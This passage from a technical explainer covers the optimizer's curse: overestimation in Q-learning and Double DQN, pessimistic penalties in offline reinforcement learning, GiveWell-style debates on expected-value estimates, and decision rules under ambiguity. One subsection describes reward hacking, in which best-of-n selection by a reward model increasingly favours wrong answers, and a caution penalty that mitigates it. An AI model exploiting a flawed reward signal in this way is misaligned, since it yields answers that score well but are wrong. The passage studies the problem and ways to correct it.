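However, splitting the data means the agent uses only part of its evidence to choose. In Smith and Winkler's example with a separation of 1.0, splitting the data in half would multiply the error in each estimate by about 1.4 and lower the chance of choosing the best option from 73% to about 63%. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, treats valuing the selected treatment and choosing a good one as separate aims, and shows that the best correction depends on the aim.

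### The same bias in Q-learning

Q-learning is a long-established reinforcement-learning algorithm that takes a maximum at every update. After action a in state s has earned a reward r and led to state s′, the agent moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. As *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) explains, this rule estimates the expected value of the maximum when it should estimate the maximum of the expected values. The first is never smaller than the second, and it is usually larger when the estimates contain errors.

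Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, cite a formula that Thrun and Schwartz published in 1993. If the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, and all m actions in s′ have the same true value, the target is too high by an average of

γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With four actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bias is 0.54. The agent then uses the inflated estimate for s in the targets of the states that lead to s, and taking the maximum there adds more bias. If new errors of this size arose in every state, the bias x would grow until x = 0.9(x + 0.6), which gives x = 5.4. With γ = 0.99, it would reach 59.4.

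Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that the highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not random or independent. Suppose all m actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but are not all zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is 0.5 for five actions and C = 1. Random rewards, a network that is too simple and a lack of data can all produce such errors.

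If every value were too high by the same amount, the agent would still choose correctly. In practice the errors vary between states and actions, so updates pass back wrong information about which states are better. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this overestimation from the bonus that some learning methods deliberately add to uncertain actions to encourage exploration. They stress that overestimation appears after an update, when the agent seems to have learned the value.

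"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measured this overestimation in DQN, the method that learned to label clothing in the previous section. By the end of training on six Atari video games, DQN's value estimates were well above the discounted reward that its policies earned. In two games the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores dropped when they began. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not have caused the errors.

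### Two value estimates instead of one

Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses separate evidence to identify the best action and to estimate its value. The agent learns two sets of values, Q₁ and Q₂, and uses each experience to update only one of them, picked at random. When it updates Q₁, it finds the action with the highest Q₁ value in the next state but uses that action's Q₂ value in the update. When it updates Q₂, it reverses the roles.

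Choosing an action with one set of estimates and valuing it with a separate set removes the overestimate, but it can introduce an underestimate. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The first set of estimates leads to the wrong choice 24% of the time. The second set's estimate of the chosen action is correct on average, so the result averages 0.76, while the best action is worth 1.

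*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) is more cautious. The agent learns several sets of values, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and finds the action whose lowest estimate is highest. With one set, the method is ordinary Q-learning, and adding sets lowers the estimates. The next table compares the methods on two actions, with the same error in every estimate. In practice, splitting the data would make the estimates noisier.

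| How the agent values the next state | Average error, both actions worth 0 | Average error, actions worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate from one set | +0.56 | +0.20 |
| Double Q-learning | 0 | −0.24 |
| Maxmin with two sets | −0.10 | −0.44 |

No method in the table is accurate in both cases. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) notes that the bias can be significant in either direction, depending on the problem, and proposes a method whose bias can be adjusted. Underestimates can also affect the agent's policy. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that, in a simple model with estimation errors, Double Q-learning can settle on more than one set of values, so an agent may get stuck with a poor policy.

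Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks as Double DQN. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network to stabilize training. In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy estimates its value. The resulting estimates were much closer to the rewards the agent earned, and scores rose considerably on several games. Since Double DQN changes little else, the improvement is good evidence that the overestimates had been harming DQN's policies.

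The older copy is not independent of the current network, however, because it was the current network a short time before. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) therefore trains two value functions and uses each to evaluate the actions that the other rates highest. The two functions learn from different samples of experience but share most of a network. This method overestimated less than Double DQN and scored higher on 47 of 57 Atari games, but ran about 11% slower.

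Many agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel, use actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses the action and another, the critic, estimates its value. It is common to train two critics and use the lower of their estimates in the target. Two widely used algorithms, TD3 and Soft Actor-Critic, popularized this technique, called clipped double Q-learning. If the critics have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower estimate of any fixed action is 0.56 too low on average. This counters the bias from the actor's preference for overrated actions, but the two biases need not cancel. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* finds that this method can get stuck in the same way as Double Q-learning.

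### Searching a flawed model

An agent that plans with a learned model may compare thousands of plans, which gives it many chances to find one whose value is overestimated. Suppose the model's estimates are correct for 999 of every 1,000 plans, none of them worth more than 5. The remaining plan has an estimated value of 50, but following it would lose 100. If the agent examines 10 random plans and picks the one with the highest estimate, it has a 1% chance of picking an overestimated plan. That chance rises to 63% with 1,000 plans and over 99% with 5,000. A more thorough search therefore makes the agent do worse, even though the model is the same.

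*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that this kind of error can survive the usual safeguards. In its example, a simple model fitted to randomized data predicts the outcome of a treatment at any level from 0 to 1. The model passes the paper's conditions for accuracy, stability and calibration. It recommends a treatment of 1 and predicts a benefit that can be arbitrarily large, but the real benefit is zero. Choosing the treatment on one dataset and estimating its benefit on another does not help, because the model has the wrong form. It is accurate on average over the treatments in the data but much less accurate at the one the optimizer selects.

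The proof covers a single decision, but a planner that looks many steps ahead faces the same problem. Shrinkage can help only if s reflects how reliable the prediction is for the chosen plan. The model predicts nearly all plans correctly, so an s averaged over all of them would be far too low for the one it gets wrong. If mistakes do little harm, the agent can try the plan, add the result to its data and plan again. Otherwise, it needs to lower the value of poorly supported plans before choosing, which the next section covers.

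### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument about donations in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He criticized multiplying rough guesses together to estimate each charity's expected value per dollar, then giving to the charity with the highest estimate. Such a ranking ignores how reliable each estimate is.

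Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would prefer the second. He points to a beer-rating site that in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would rate the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70. The site had no formal reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

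He then considers extravagant claims. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone estimates an action's value at X, with an error that also has a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage formula gives

X / (X² + 1)

The adjusted estimate is 0.099 when X is 10 and 0.010 when X is 100, so a bigger claim with this much uncertainty should count for less. A fixed discount does not have this effect, because a donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless still values the action at 0.0001X, which is enormous if X is large enough.

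Karnofsky also argues that people can rarely make the proper adjustment with an explicit formula, because they cannot justify a particular prior. He relies partly on intuition and gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that Karnofsky had conflated two questions, whether to maximise expected value and how to calculate it. Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting. For example, someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next. But once a donor has the correct posterior means, choosing the option with the highest mean is still right, and lowering that mean again for uncertainty would count the same uncertainty twice.

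Ord also denied that a normal prior suits extravagant claims, and the result for large X depends on that prior. Suppose instead that the action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worth X, however large X is, and is otherwise worth 0. If the estimate is X and its error is also X, the corrected value is about 0.00165X, which grows without limit as X increases. Karnofsky's conclusion therefore requires the prior probability of a huge effect to fall quickly as the size of the effect increases.

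Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much a milder disagreement can matter. He took an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, could save a life for $100, and assumed this figure described a charity in the top 5%. His prior estimate for a charity is then $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but $260 if they differ by only a factor of 10.

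In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), a former GiveWell analyst doubts that donors can settle such questions. Smith and Winkler's correction may work well for an organisation with long records of estimates and measured results, but most charitable programmes have neither. The analyst objects to treating ignorance as a probability distribution and to calling Karnofsky's intuitive judgement a Bayesian adjustment, and recommends comparing several different models and favouring projects whose results donors can observe. A reinforcement learner that repeats similar choices is better placed than these donors because it can record its own estimates and results, at least for actions it can safely try.

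## Lowering value estimates by their uncertainty

An agent can allow for unreliable estimates by subtracting something from each one before it compares them. If Q̂(a) is the estimated value of action a and u(a) is the standard error of that estimate, the agent takes the action with the highest

Q̂(a) − k u(a)

where k sets how cautious it is. Researchers call this rule pessimism. The opposite rule, optimism, adds k u(a) as a bonus.

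In the previous section, action A had an estimate of 10 and an error of 5, and action B had an estimate of 6 and an error of 1. Their penalised scores are 10 − 5k and 6 − k. Both equal 5 at k = 1, so the agent chooses A when k is below 1 and B when it is above. If the penalty is instead added as a bonus, the agent chooses A at any k. Unlike shrinkage, the penalty needs no prior and lowers every uncertain estimate, including those that are already too low.

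### When to add and when to subtract

Suppose B is really worth 6 and A is really worth 2, but A's estimate comes from a single trial. With a bonus of k = 1, A scores 15 and B scores 7, so the agent tries A. If each further trial yields 2, A's average after four trials is 4 and its error is 2.5, for a score of 6.5. The agent then goes back to B, having lost 4 on each of three trials. If A had been worth 15, the agent would have discovered this and gained 9 on every later step.

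With a penalty of k = 1.5, A scores 2.5 and B scores 4.5, so the agent chooses B. Each use of B reduces B's error and raises its score, while A's score never changes, so the agent will never find out whether A is worth 15. An agent that can try an action, learn from the result and recover from a mistake should usually prefer the bonus, which is a substitute for the Bayes-adaptive planning described earlier and takes less computation.

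A bonus for uncertainty works because the agent tries the actions whose values the bonus inflates, then corrects its estimates. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must settle on a policy using only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records. A bonus would lead it to choose the actions with the least evidence, and it would discover its errors only when treating real patients. A bonus is also risky when an agent could learn from a mistake but not undo it, as when a bad setting wrecks a turbine. In both cases, it is safer to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the value estimates.

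In *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*, Hans (2014) used the uncertainty of an estimated model both to avoid poor policies and to explore efficiently.

### A pessimistic Bellman update

Guo (2026), in *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, replaces the usual Q-learning target with a pessimistic one:

y = r + γ max [ μ(s′, a′) − k σ(s′, a′) ]

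The reward r and the next state s′ come from the dataset. μ is the current value estimate for an action a′ in s′, and σ is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about that value. The maximum covers only supported actions, which are those the data collector would take in s′ with at least some minimum probability.

For example, let r = 1, γ = 0.9 and k = 2. In the next state the agent can take A, B or a third action, C, which has an estimate of 30 but almost never appears in the data.

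| Version of the update | Next action it assumes | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | C, valued at 30 | 28 |
| Supported actions only | A, valued at 10 | 10 |
| Supported actions and penalty | B, valued at 6 − 2 = 4 | 4.6 |

The agent computes such a target for every recorded step, fits its value estimates to the targets, and repeats. Penalties on later steps therefore lower the values of earlier states. If every estimate carries a penalty of 1, the value at the start falls by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. This equals one standard error of the discounted total if each step has a standard error of 1 and the agent makes the same error at every step. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the total is only 2.3. A penalty at every step can therefore make the agent much more cautious than one would expect from k.

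### Errors from counts

Where states and actions are few, the agent can work out its errors from how often it has seen each outcome. Schneegass and Udluft of the engineering company Siemens, with Martinetz of the University of Lübeck, developed such a method in 2008 for industrial control, where a policy that fails because of scarce data is unacceptable. Their paper, *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the error in each transition probability. If an outcome follows an action in a fraction p of n trials, the estimated variance of p is

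p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

The gamble from the first section pays 10 or loses 100, while a safe action always pays 2. If the gamble has paid off in 95% of the agent's trials, its estimated value is 4.5, and the error in that value is 110 times the error in p, the estimated probability that the gamble pays off.

| Record of the gamble | Error in its value | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
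| 19 successes in 20 | 5.5 | −1.0 | −6.5 |
| 190 successes in 200 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 950 successes in 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

At either k, the agent should take the safe action with 20 trials and gamble with 1,000. With 200 trials, the choice depends on k.

The formula fails when every trial has succeeded. After ten successes in ten trials, the error is zero, so the gamble keeps its full estimate of 10. Schneegass and colleagues also allow a Bayesian version, which starts with imaginary earlier results. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, the estimated value after the same ten trials is 0.8, with an error of 8.4, and any positive k favours the safe action.

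### Carrying errors through a plan

An error in a transition probability matters more if the state it leads to is very good or very bad. Schneegass and colleagues account for this by updating a matrix of errors alongside the values. At each iteration they compute

Cov(Q, P, R) ← D Cov(Q, P, R) Dᵀ

where Cov holds the variances and covariances of the action values Q, the transition probabilities P and the rewards R, and D holds the rate at which each new value changes with each of these inputs. For a machine that earns the same unknown reward at every step, an error of 0.1 in that reward becomes an error of 1 in its value when γ = 0.9.

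Their method uses the penalty to choose actions but passes back the unpenalised values. It passes the errors back separately, so the agent does not subtract them again at every step. The method also has to apply the penalty during planning, not just at the end, because it computes the errors for the policy it is evaluating. If the agent applied the penalty only at the end and chose different actions as a result, those errors would no longer apply to the policy it follows.

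Lowering value estimates by their uncertainty can make the planner switch back and forth between actions. Once a policy relies on an action every time it returns to a state, the uncertainty about that action's value grows, and the alternative looks better. Schneegass and colleagues therefore let the policy mix actions at random. If two actions each have an estimate of 5 and independent errors of 2, either one alone scores 3 with k = 1. An even mixture has the same average reward, but its error is only 1.41 because it doesn't depend on a single estimate, so it scores 3.59.

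They tried the method on artificial problems and on gas turbine control, and reported that it even raised average performance for an important class of problems. However, the full error matrix takes a lot of memory and computation. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the covariances between action values alone fill a table with 100 million entries. Hans later developed an approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the matrix. For problems with continuous states, he trained ensembles of neural-network policies, which produced good policies more reliably in every domain he tried.

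### Errors from ensembles and Gaussian processes

With an ensemble, the spread of the members' estimates replaces these calculations. In an earlier example, five models gave the gamble an average success probability of 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The gamble's estimated value is then 2.3, just above the safe action's 2, and its error is 13.2, so a k of only 0.03 reverses the choice. If all five models had predicted 0.93, no k would reverse it, even if they all shared the same mistake.

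A Gaussian process treats the whole value function as unknown and assumes that similar states have similar values. Its error is small near the data and grows with distance. In Guo's simulations, states are points in a 1-by-1 square, and the standard deviation of a value before any data is 0.5. With these settings, one observation with a noise of 0.08 reduces the standard deviation to 0.08 for that state and action. It is still 0.44 for the same action in a state 0.3 away, and almost exactly 0.5 for a different action in the same state, because the model assumes that the values of different actions are nearly unrelated.

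Guo warns that subtracting kσ from a value estimate does not automatically give a lower confidence bound, which is a number that the true value exceeds with a known probability. The Gaussian process treats its targets as independent measurements, but the agent computed them from its own earlier estimates.

### What the data must cover

If the errors are correctly sized, a short argument shows what the penalty achieves. Suppose every true value Q(a) lies within k u(a) of its estimate. Let a be the action the agent chooses and g any good action it could have taken. Then

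Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − k u(a) ≥ Q̂(g) − k u(g) ≥ Q(g) − 2k u(g)

The middle step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest penalised score. It loses at most 2k u(g) compared with the good action, however badly it has estimated the others. With k = 2 and an error of 0.1 for the good action, the loss is at most 0.4. Without the penalty, the agent may choose an action with an error of 5 and lose up to 10.2.

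For a sequence of decisions, the agent needs accurate estimates wherever a good policy would take it. Records of competent doctors may therefore be enough to learn a good treatment policy, even if they include no examples of treatments those doctors avoid. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results of this kind, which measure coverage by a concentrability coefficient. The coefficient compares how often a good policy would visit each situation with how often the data include it. If a good policy spends 20% of its steps in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, the ratio is 20. The larger the coefficient, the more data the agent needs. If the data omit a situation that the good policy relies on, the coefficient is infinite, and no amount of data is enough without further assumptions. The data requirement also grows with 1/ε², where ε is the loss the agent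 will accept, so halving the loss takes about four times the data.

Guo proves a bound that does not require correctly sized errors. Compared with the best possible action in a state, the agent loses at most the sum of four terms:

- the coverage gap, which is how much better the best action is than the best supported action
- the estimation error for the best supported action
- the estimation error for the action it chose
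- the penalty on the best supported action.

More data can shrink the last three terms, but the coverage gap stays the same unless the data begin to include better actions. If the best action is worth 12 and the best action supported by the data is worth 9, the agent may lose 3 however accurate its estimates are. The bound for a whole policy adds up the largest value each term takes in any state and divides the sum by 1 − γ.

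### An action that the data rarely include

Guo tested the penalty in a simulation with four actions. The agent learned from a recorded sequence of steps in its own task and from records of whichever of five related tasks seemed useful. Action 4 made up only 3% of the recorded steps in the agent's own task, so a record of 30 steps contained about one example of it. An action needed a probability of at least 1% to count as supported, so all four were available. After learning, the agent used the same fitted model to choose actions in 1,600 test states, once by the highest μ and once by the highest μ − 0.75σ. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions.

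| Recorded steps per task | Chose action 4 without penalty | Chose action 4 with penalty | Gain in true value from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49.17% | 23.21% | 0.053 |
| 50 | 43.23% | 22.95% | 0.042 |
| 80 | 29.25% | 13.09% | 0.034 |
| 120 | 12.39% | 3.07% | 0.021 |
| 170 | 2.02% | 0.10% | 0.004 |

With 30 steps, the penalty reduced the average shortfall relative to the best action from 0.118 to 0.065. Its benefit almost disappeared with 170 steps, when neither rule chose action 4 often.

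In every row, the gain is about 0.2 for each choice of action 4 that the penalty prevented. In the simulation, action 4's baseline value was 0.17 to 0.23 below those of the other actions, so avoiding it explains nearly all of the gain. The same penalty would have done harm if action 4, which was rarely recorded, had been the best action.

The comparison also favoured the penalty in two less obvious ways. First, the Gaussian process started with an estimate of 0 for every action, but the true values averaged about −0.25 for the three common actions and −0.45 for action 4. An action with almost no data kept an estimate near 0, so it looked better than the common ones. A lower starting estimate might have removed part of this problem without any penalty. Second, both rules used a model trained on penalised targets. This probably lowered the estimates of the common actions further and made the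 rule without a final penalty more likely to choose action 4. The experiment therefore shows what a penalty adds at the last step, but not how an agent with no pessimism at all would have performed.

### Picking one answer from many

Language models can face a similar problem when they generate many answers to a question and a second network, the reward model, picks the one with the highest score. A larger number of answers gives the reward model more chances to overrate a bad one. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call the resulting decline reward hacking and subtract a "caution" term from each score:

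score − λ × (prediction error)²

The prediction error comes from a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The error is low for answers like those the network was trained on and high for unusual ones. Exploration methods add the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty, whereas a cautious method subtracts it.

The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and three sets of questions: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics), and BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). The caution network trained only on answers to GSM8K's training questions. The next table gives the percentage of correct choices from 512 answers.

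| What determined the choice | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score with caution term | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Caution term alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model peaked at 79.3% and then declined as the number of answers grew. With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

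Caution alone, without the reward model's scores, did nearly as well as the two combined on GSM8K and better on both harder sets. If caution had only corrected the least reliable scores, ignoring all of them should have hurt, so much of its benefit probably came from preferring answers that looked typical. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the wrong format first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th. Preferring typical answers helps when they are usually right, but it could also mean rejecting an unusual but correct answer.

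In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimate a reward model from people's comparisons of answers, allowing some people to be less reliable judges than others. They derive a confidence interval for each answer's score, and the system picks the answer whose interval has the highest lower limit. They prove that the expected loss compared with an ideal choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features of the answers.

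### Setting the size of the penalty

The outcome can depend on k, as it did for the gamble with 200 recorded trials. One option is to derive k from a probability. If errors are normally distributed, a k of 2 gives a lower limit, two standard errors below the estimate, that the true value exceeds 97.7% of the time. But an agent that compares 1,000 actions this way should expect about 23 of the lower limits to be too high. To be 97.7% sure that none of the 1,000 limits is too high, it needs a k of about 4.1.

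Another option is to try several values and see what works. Yu and colleagues did this on GSM8K, scaling the scores and the caution so that both varied by the same amount. They also tried measuring novelty with the features of a random network instead of the reward model's.

| Weight on caution | Accuracy with reward-model features | Accuracy with random features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
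| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (caution only) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

Weights k from 0.6 to 1 all worked well, so k did not need precise tuning here. However, the experimenters could check the answers, and an offline agent that cannot test its policies cannot choose k this way.

Changing k cannot easily make up for a poor measure of uncertainty. Even with the best k, the measure in the second column recovered less than 4 percentage points, compared with nearly 10 for the reward model's features. Larger caution networks reproduced those features with about half the error of the small ones but led to slightly worse choices. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks had also become good at reproducing the features of unusual answers, and so no longer flagged those answers.

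A penalty based on the amount of data also doesn't correct a systematic error. In an earlier section, an agent that misread its state a quarter of the time learned a success rate of 0.65 when the true rate was 0.8. After 10,000 trials credited to that state, the count-based formula would give an error of 0.005, while the actual error would be 0.15.

### Good actions forgone

Pessimism can also make an agent give up value. If the estimates for A and B are the correct expected values given everything the agent knows, A is worth 4 more than B on average, and any k above 1 makes the agent give up that 4 by choosing B. Toby Ord warned against this double counting of uncertainty.

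In practice few agents have estimates that good, and the penalty then roughly corrects for the optimizer's curse. It may also be justified if the agent's designers care more about a minimum level of performance than about the highest average.

However, guaranteeing a minimum level of performance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the best choice. With k = 2, A's value could be anywhere from 0 to 20 and B's from 4 to 8. Choosing B guarantees at least 4, while choosing A guarantees only 0. But the agent could miss out on 16 by choosing B and only 8 by choosing A.

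### Which criterion favours pessimism

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao et al., 2021) showed that this difference also matters in theory. It studied the simplest offline problem, a batch bandit, in which the agent chooses an action using a fixed set of past results for each action. It compared rules by their regret, the loss relative to the best action, in each rule's worst environment. By this standard, rules that subtract a penalty, add a bonus or do neither are all minimax optimal, meaning that no rule can improve on their worst-case regret by more than a constant factor.

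Opposite rules can tie. Suppose, for example, that the data contain 10,000 results for action 1 and one result for action 2, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.01 and 1. The table gives the most the agent can lose if both estimates are within two standard errors of the true values.

| Rule | If action 1 is better | If action 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
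| Penalty with k = 2 | 0.04 | 4 |
| No adjustment | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| Bonus with k = 2 | 4 | 0.04 |

Each rule's worst case is a few times the larger error. The penalty does badly when the better action has hardly any data, and the bonus does badly when the better action has plenty. Xiao and colleagues also prove that any rule that performs optimally in one environment does far worse than necessary in another.

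They then propose a criterion that does favour pessimism. It measures regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the data. In the example, this means dividing each loss by the error for the better action. The worst result is then 4 for the penalty, 202 for no adjustment and 400 for the bonus. Under this criterion, the loss must be small when the data cover a good action well but can be large when they do not.

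The source of the data determines whether that standard is reasonable. Hospital records and the logs of experienced operators probably contain many examples of good actions, so the first column of the table is more relevant to them. If the data came from a poor policy that rarely tried the best action, a pessimistic agent will probably keep avoiding that action.

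## Decision rules for when no single probability is trusted

Whether lowering uncertain estimates is a good policy depends on the criterion for judging it. The choice of criterion matters just as much in a single decision when the agent has no probability that it trusts. Suppose an agent is in one of two states and has three actions with these utilities:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
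| A | 10 | −8 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 7 | −3 |

If p is the probability of state 1, the expected utilities are 18p − 8 for A, 2p + 1 for B and 10p − 3 for C. At p = 0.65 these are 3.7, 2.3 and 3.5, so the agent should take A. But A is best only when p is above 0.625. C is best between 0.5 and 0.625, and B is best below 0.5. An agent that cannot tell 0.65 from 0.60 therefore has reason to want a rule that depends less on the exact value of p.

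### Rules that use no probabilities

Maximin judges each action by its worst outcome:

choose the a with the highest min_s U(a, s)

The worst outcomes are −8, 1 and −3, so the agent takes B. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, and the choice depends only on each action's worst one. The agent would still take B if A's result in state 1 were 1,000, or if A's result in state 2 improved from −8 to 0.99.

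The opposite rule, maximax, judges each action by its best outcome and picks A. Sabbadin (2013) describes it as "very adventurous" and maximin as conservative. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the two:

H(a) = α max_s U(a, s) + (1 − α) min_s U(a, s)

where α runs from 0 for a complete pessimist to 1 for a complete optimist. With α = 0.6 the scores are 2.8, 2.2 and 3.0, so the agent takes C. All three actions do best in state 1, so α has the same effect here as p. In general it does not, because the rule gives the weight α to each action's best outcome in whichever state that occurs. An action that paid 1 in state 1 and 3 in state 2 would always tie with B, even if state 1 were almost certain.

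Sabbadin uses a softer version of maximin, in which a bad outcome counts only as far as it is plausible. If π(x) is the plausibility of outcome x and μ(x) is how satisfactory it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an action's score is the lowest value of max(1 − π(x), μ(x)) across its outcomes. A gamble with a fully plausible perfect outcome and a worthless one whose plausibility is 0.2 scores 0.8, so it beats a safe action with a satisfaction of 0.5. If the plausibility of the worthless outcome rises to 0.7, the gamble scores 0.3 and loses. The agent needs no probabilities or utilities, but it must be able to compare plausibility and satisfaction on a single scale.

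Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available in the same state:

choose the a with the lowest max_s [ max_a′ U(a′, s) − U(a, s) ]

In state 1 the regrets are 0 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C. In state 2 they are 9, 0 and 4. The largest regrets are therefore 9, 7 and 4, and the agent takes C. If it can randomise, it can limit its expected regret to 3.5 in either state by taking C with probability 7/8 and B otherwise.

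The agent needs the utility of every alternative to apply this rule, and an alternative it rejects can still change its choice. Adding an action D that pays −20 in state 1 and 10 in state 2 raises the best result in state 2 to 10. The largest regrets are then 18 for A, 9 for B, 13 for C and 30 for D, so the agent switches from C to B.

An agent can also use all these rules to compare procedures for using data. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, give the example of guessing the share of black balls in an urn after 50 draws, for a payoff of 1 minus the squared error. The first procedure guesses the share in the sample. The second moves that guess a tenth of the way towards one half. If the true share is 0.5, the average squared error is 0.0050 for the first procedure and 0.0041 for the second. If it is 0.1, the errors are 0.0018 and 0.0031. Both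 procedures do worst at 0.5, so maximin favours the second. Minimax regret gives the same ranking, because a perfect guess always earns 1 and regret therefore equals the squared error. An agent that considers all shares equally likely favours the first, whose average error is 0.0033 against 0.0035. That agent would do best by moving its guess about 4% of the way towards one half, while a maximin agent would move it about 12%.

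### Rules that use several probabilities

Maximin ignores evidence about which state is likely, and expected utility requires an exact probability. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave axioms for a rule in between. The agent has an uncertainty set K of probability distributions and judges each action by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it:

choose the a with the highest min_{P ∈ K} Σ P(s) U(a, s)

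Suppose the agent trusts only that p is between 0.55 and 0.75. All three actions have their lowest expected utility at 0.55, where A is worth 1.9, B 2.1 and C 2.5, so the agent takes C. If the range is 0.45 to 0.85, the lowest values are 0.1, 1.9 and 1.5, so it takes B. For a range of 0.65 ± w, the lowest expected utilities are 3.7 − 18w for A, 2.3 − 2w for B and 3.5 − 10w for C. The agent takes A if w is below 0.025, C if w is between 0.025 and 0.15, and B if w is above 0.15. This resembles the penalty in the previous section, except that the deduction also depends on how much an action's utility differs between the states.

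The width therefore decides the choice, so the agent needs a way to set it. Blesch and Eisenhauer include in the set every distribution that the data do not reject at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, using the normal approximation, if state 1 occurred on 13 of 20 past occasions, w is 0.21 and the agent takes B. With 65 of 100 it takes C, and with 6,500 of 10,000 it takes A. More evidence makes the agent bolder, although its best guess stays at 0.65. The confidence level is still a matter of judgement. At 50% confidence, the agent would take C instead of B after the same 20 occasions.

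Maxmin expected utility treats every distribution in the set alike. Smooth ambiguity aversion, which the economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed in 2005, lets the agent find some models more credible than others. It chooses the action with the highest

Σ μ_j φ(EU_j(a))

where μ_j is the agent's belief in model j and EU_j(a) is the expected utility of a under that model. The function φ increases but flattens out, so a gain under a favourable model counts for less than an equal loss under an unfavourable one. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, use an exponential form for costs. For utilities, it becomes

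V(a) = −(1/θ) ln Σ μ_j exp(−θ EU_j(a))

When θ is small, V(a) is close to the average of the EU_j(a) minus θ/2 times their variance. As θ approaches zero the rule becomes expected utility, and as θ grows without limit it becomes maxmin expected utility over the models.

Suppose the agent finds two models equally credible, one with p = 0.45 and the other with p = 0.85. Their average is still 0.65. The agent takes A if θ is below about 0.045, B if θ is above about 0.92, and C if θ is in between.

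| Rule | What it needs besides the outcomes | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p = 0.65 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 | A |
| Maximin | Nothing | −8 | 1 | −3 | B |
| Minimax regret (lowest wins) | Nothing | 9 | 7 | 4 | C |
| Hurwicz | α = 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | C |
| Maxmin expected utility | p from 0.55 to 0.75 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | C |
| Maxmin expected utility | p from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | B |
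| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Two weighted models, θ = 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | C |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Two weighted models, θ = 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | B |

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, under some continuity conditions, the smooth rule's best policy is also the best policy of an ordinary Bayesian expected-utility agent with a more pessimistic belief about the models. For C with θ = 0.2, that agent's belief in the first model is 0.69 instead of 0.5. Its average probability of state 1 is then about 0.57, and at that probability it would also take C.

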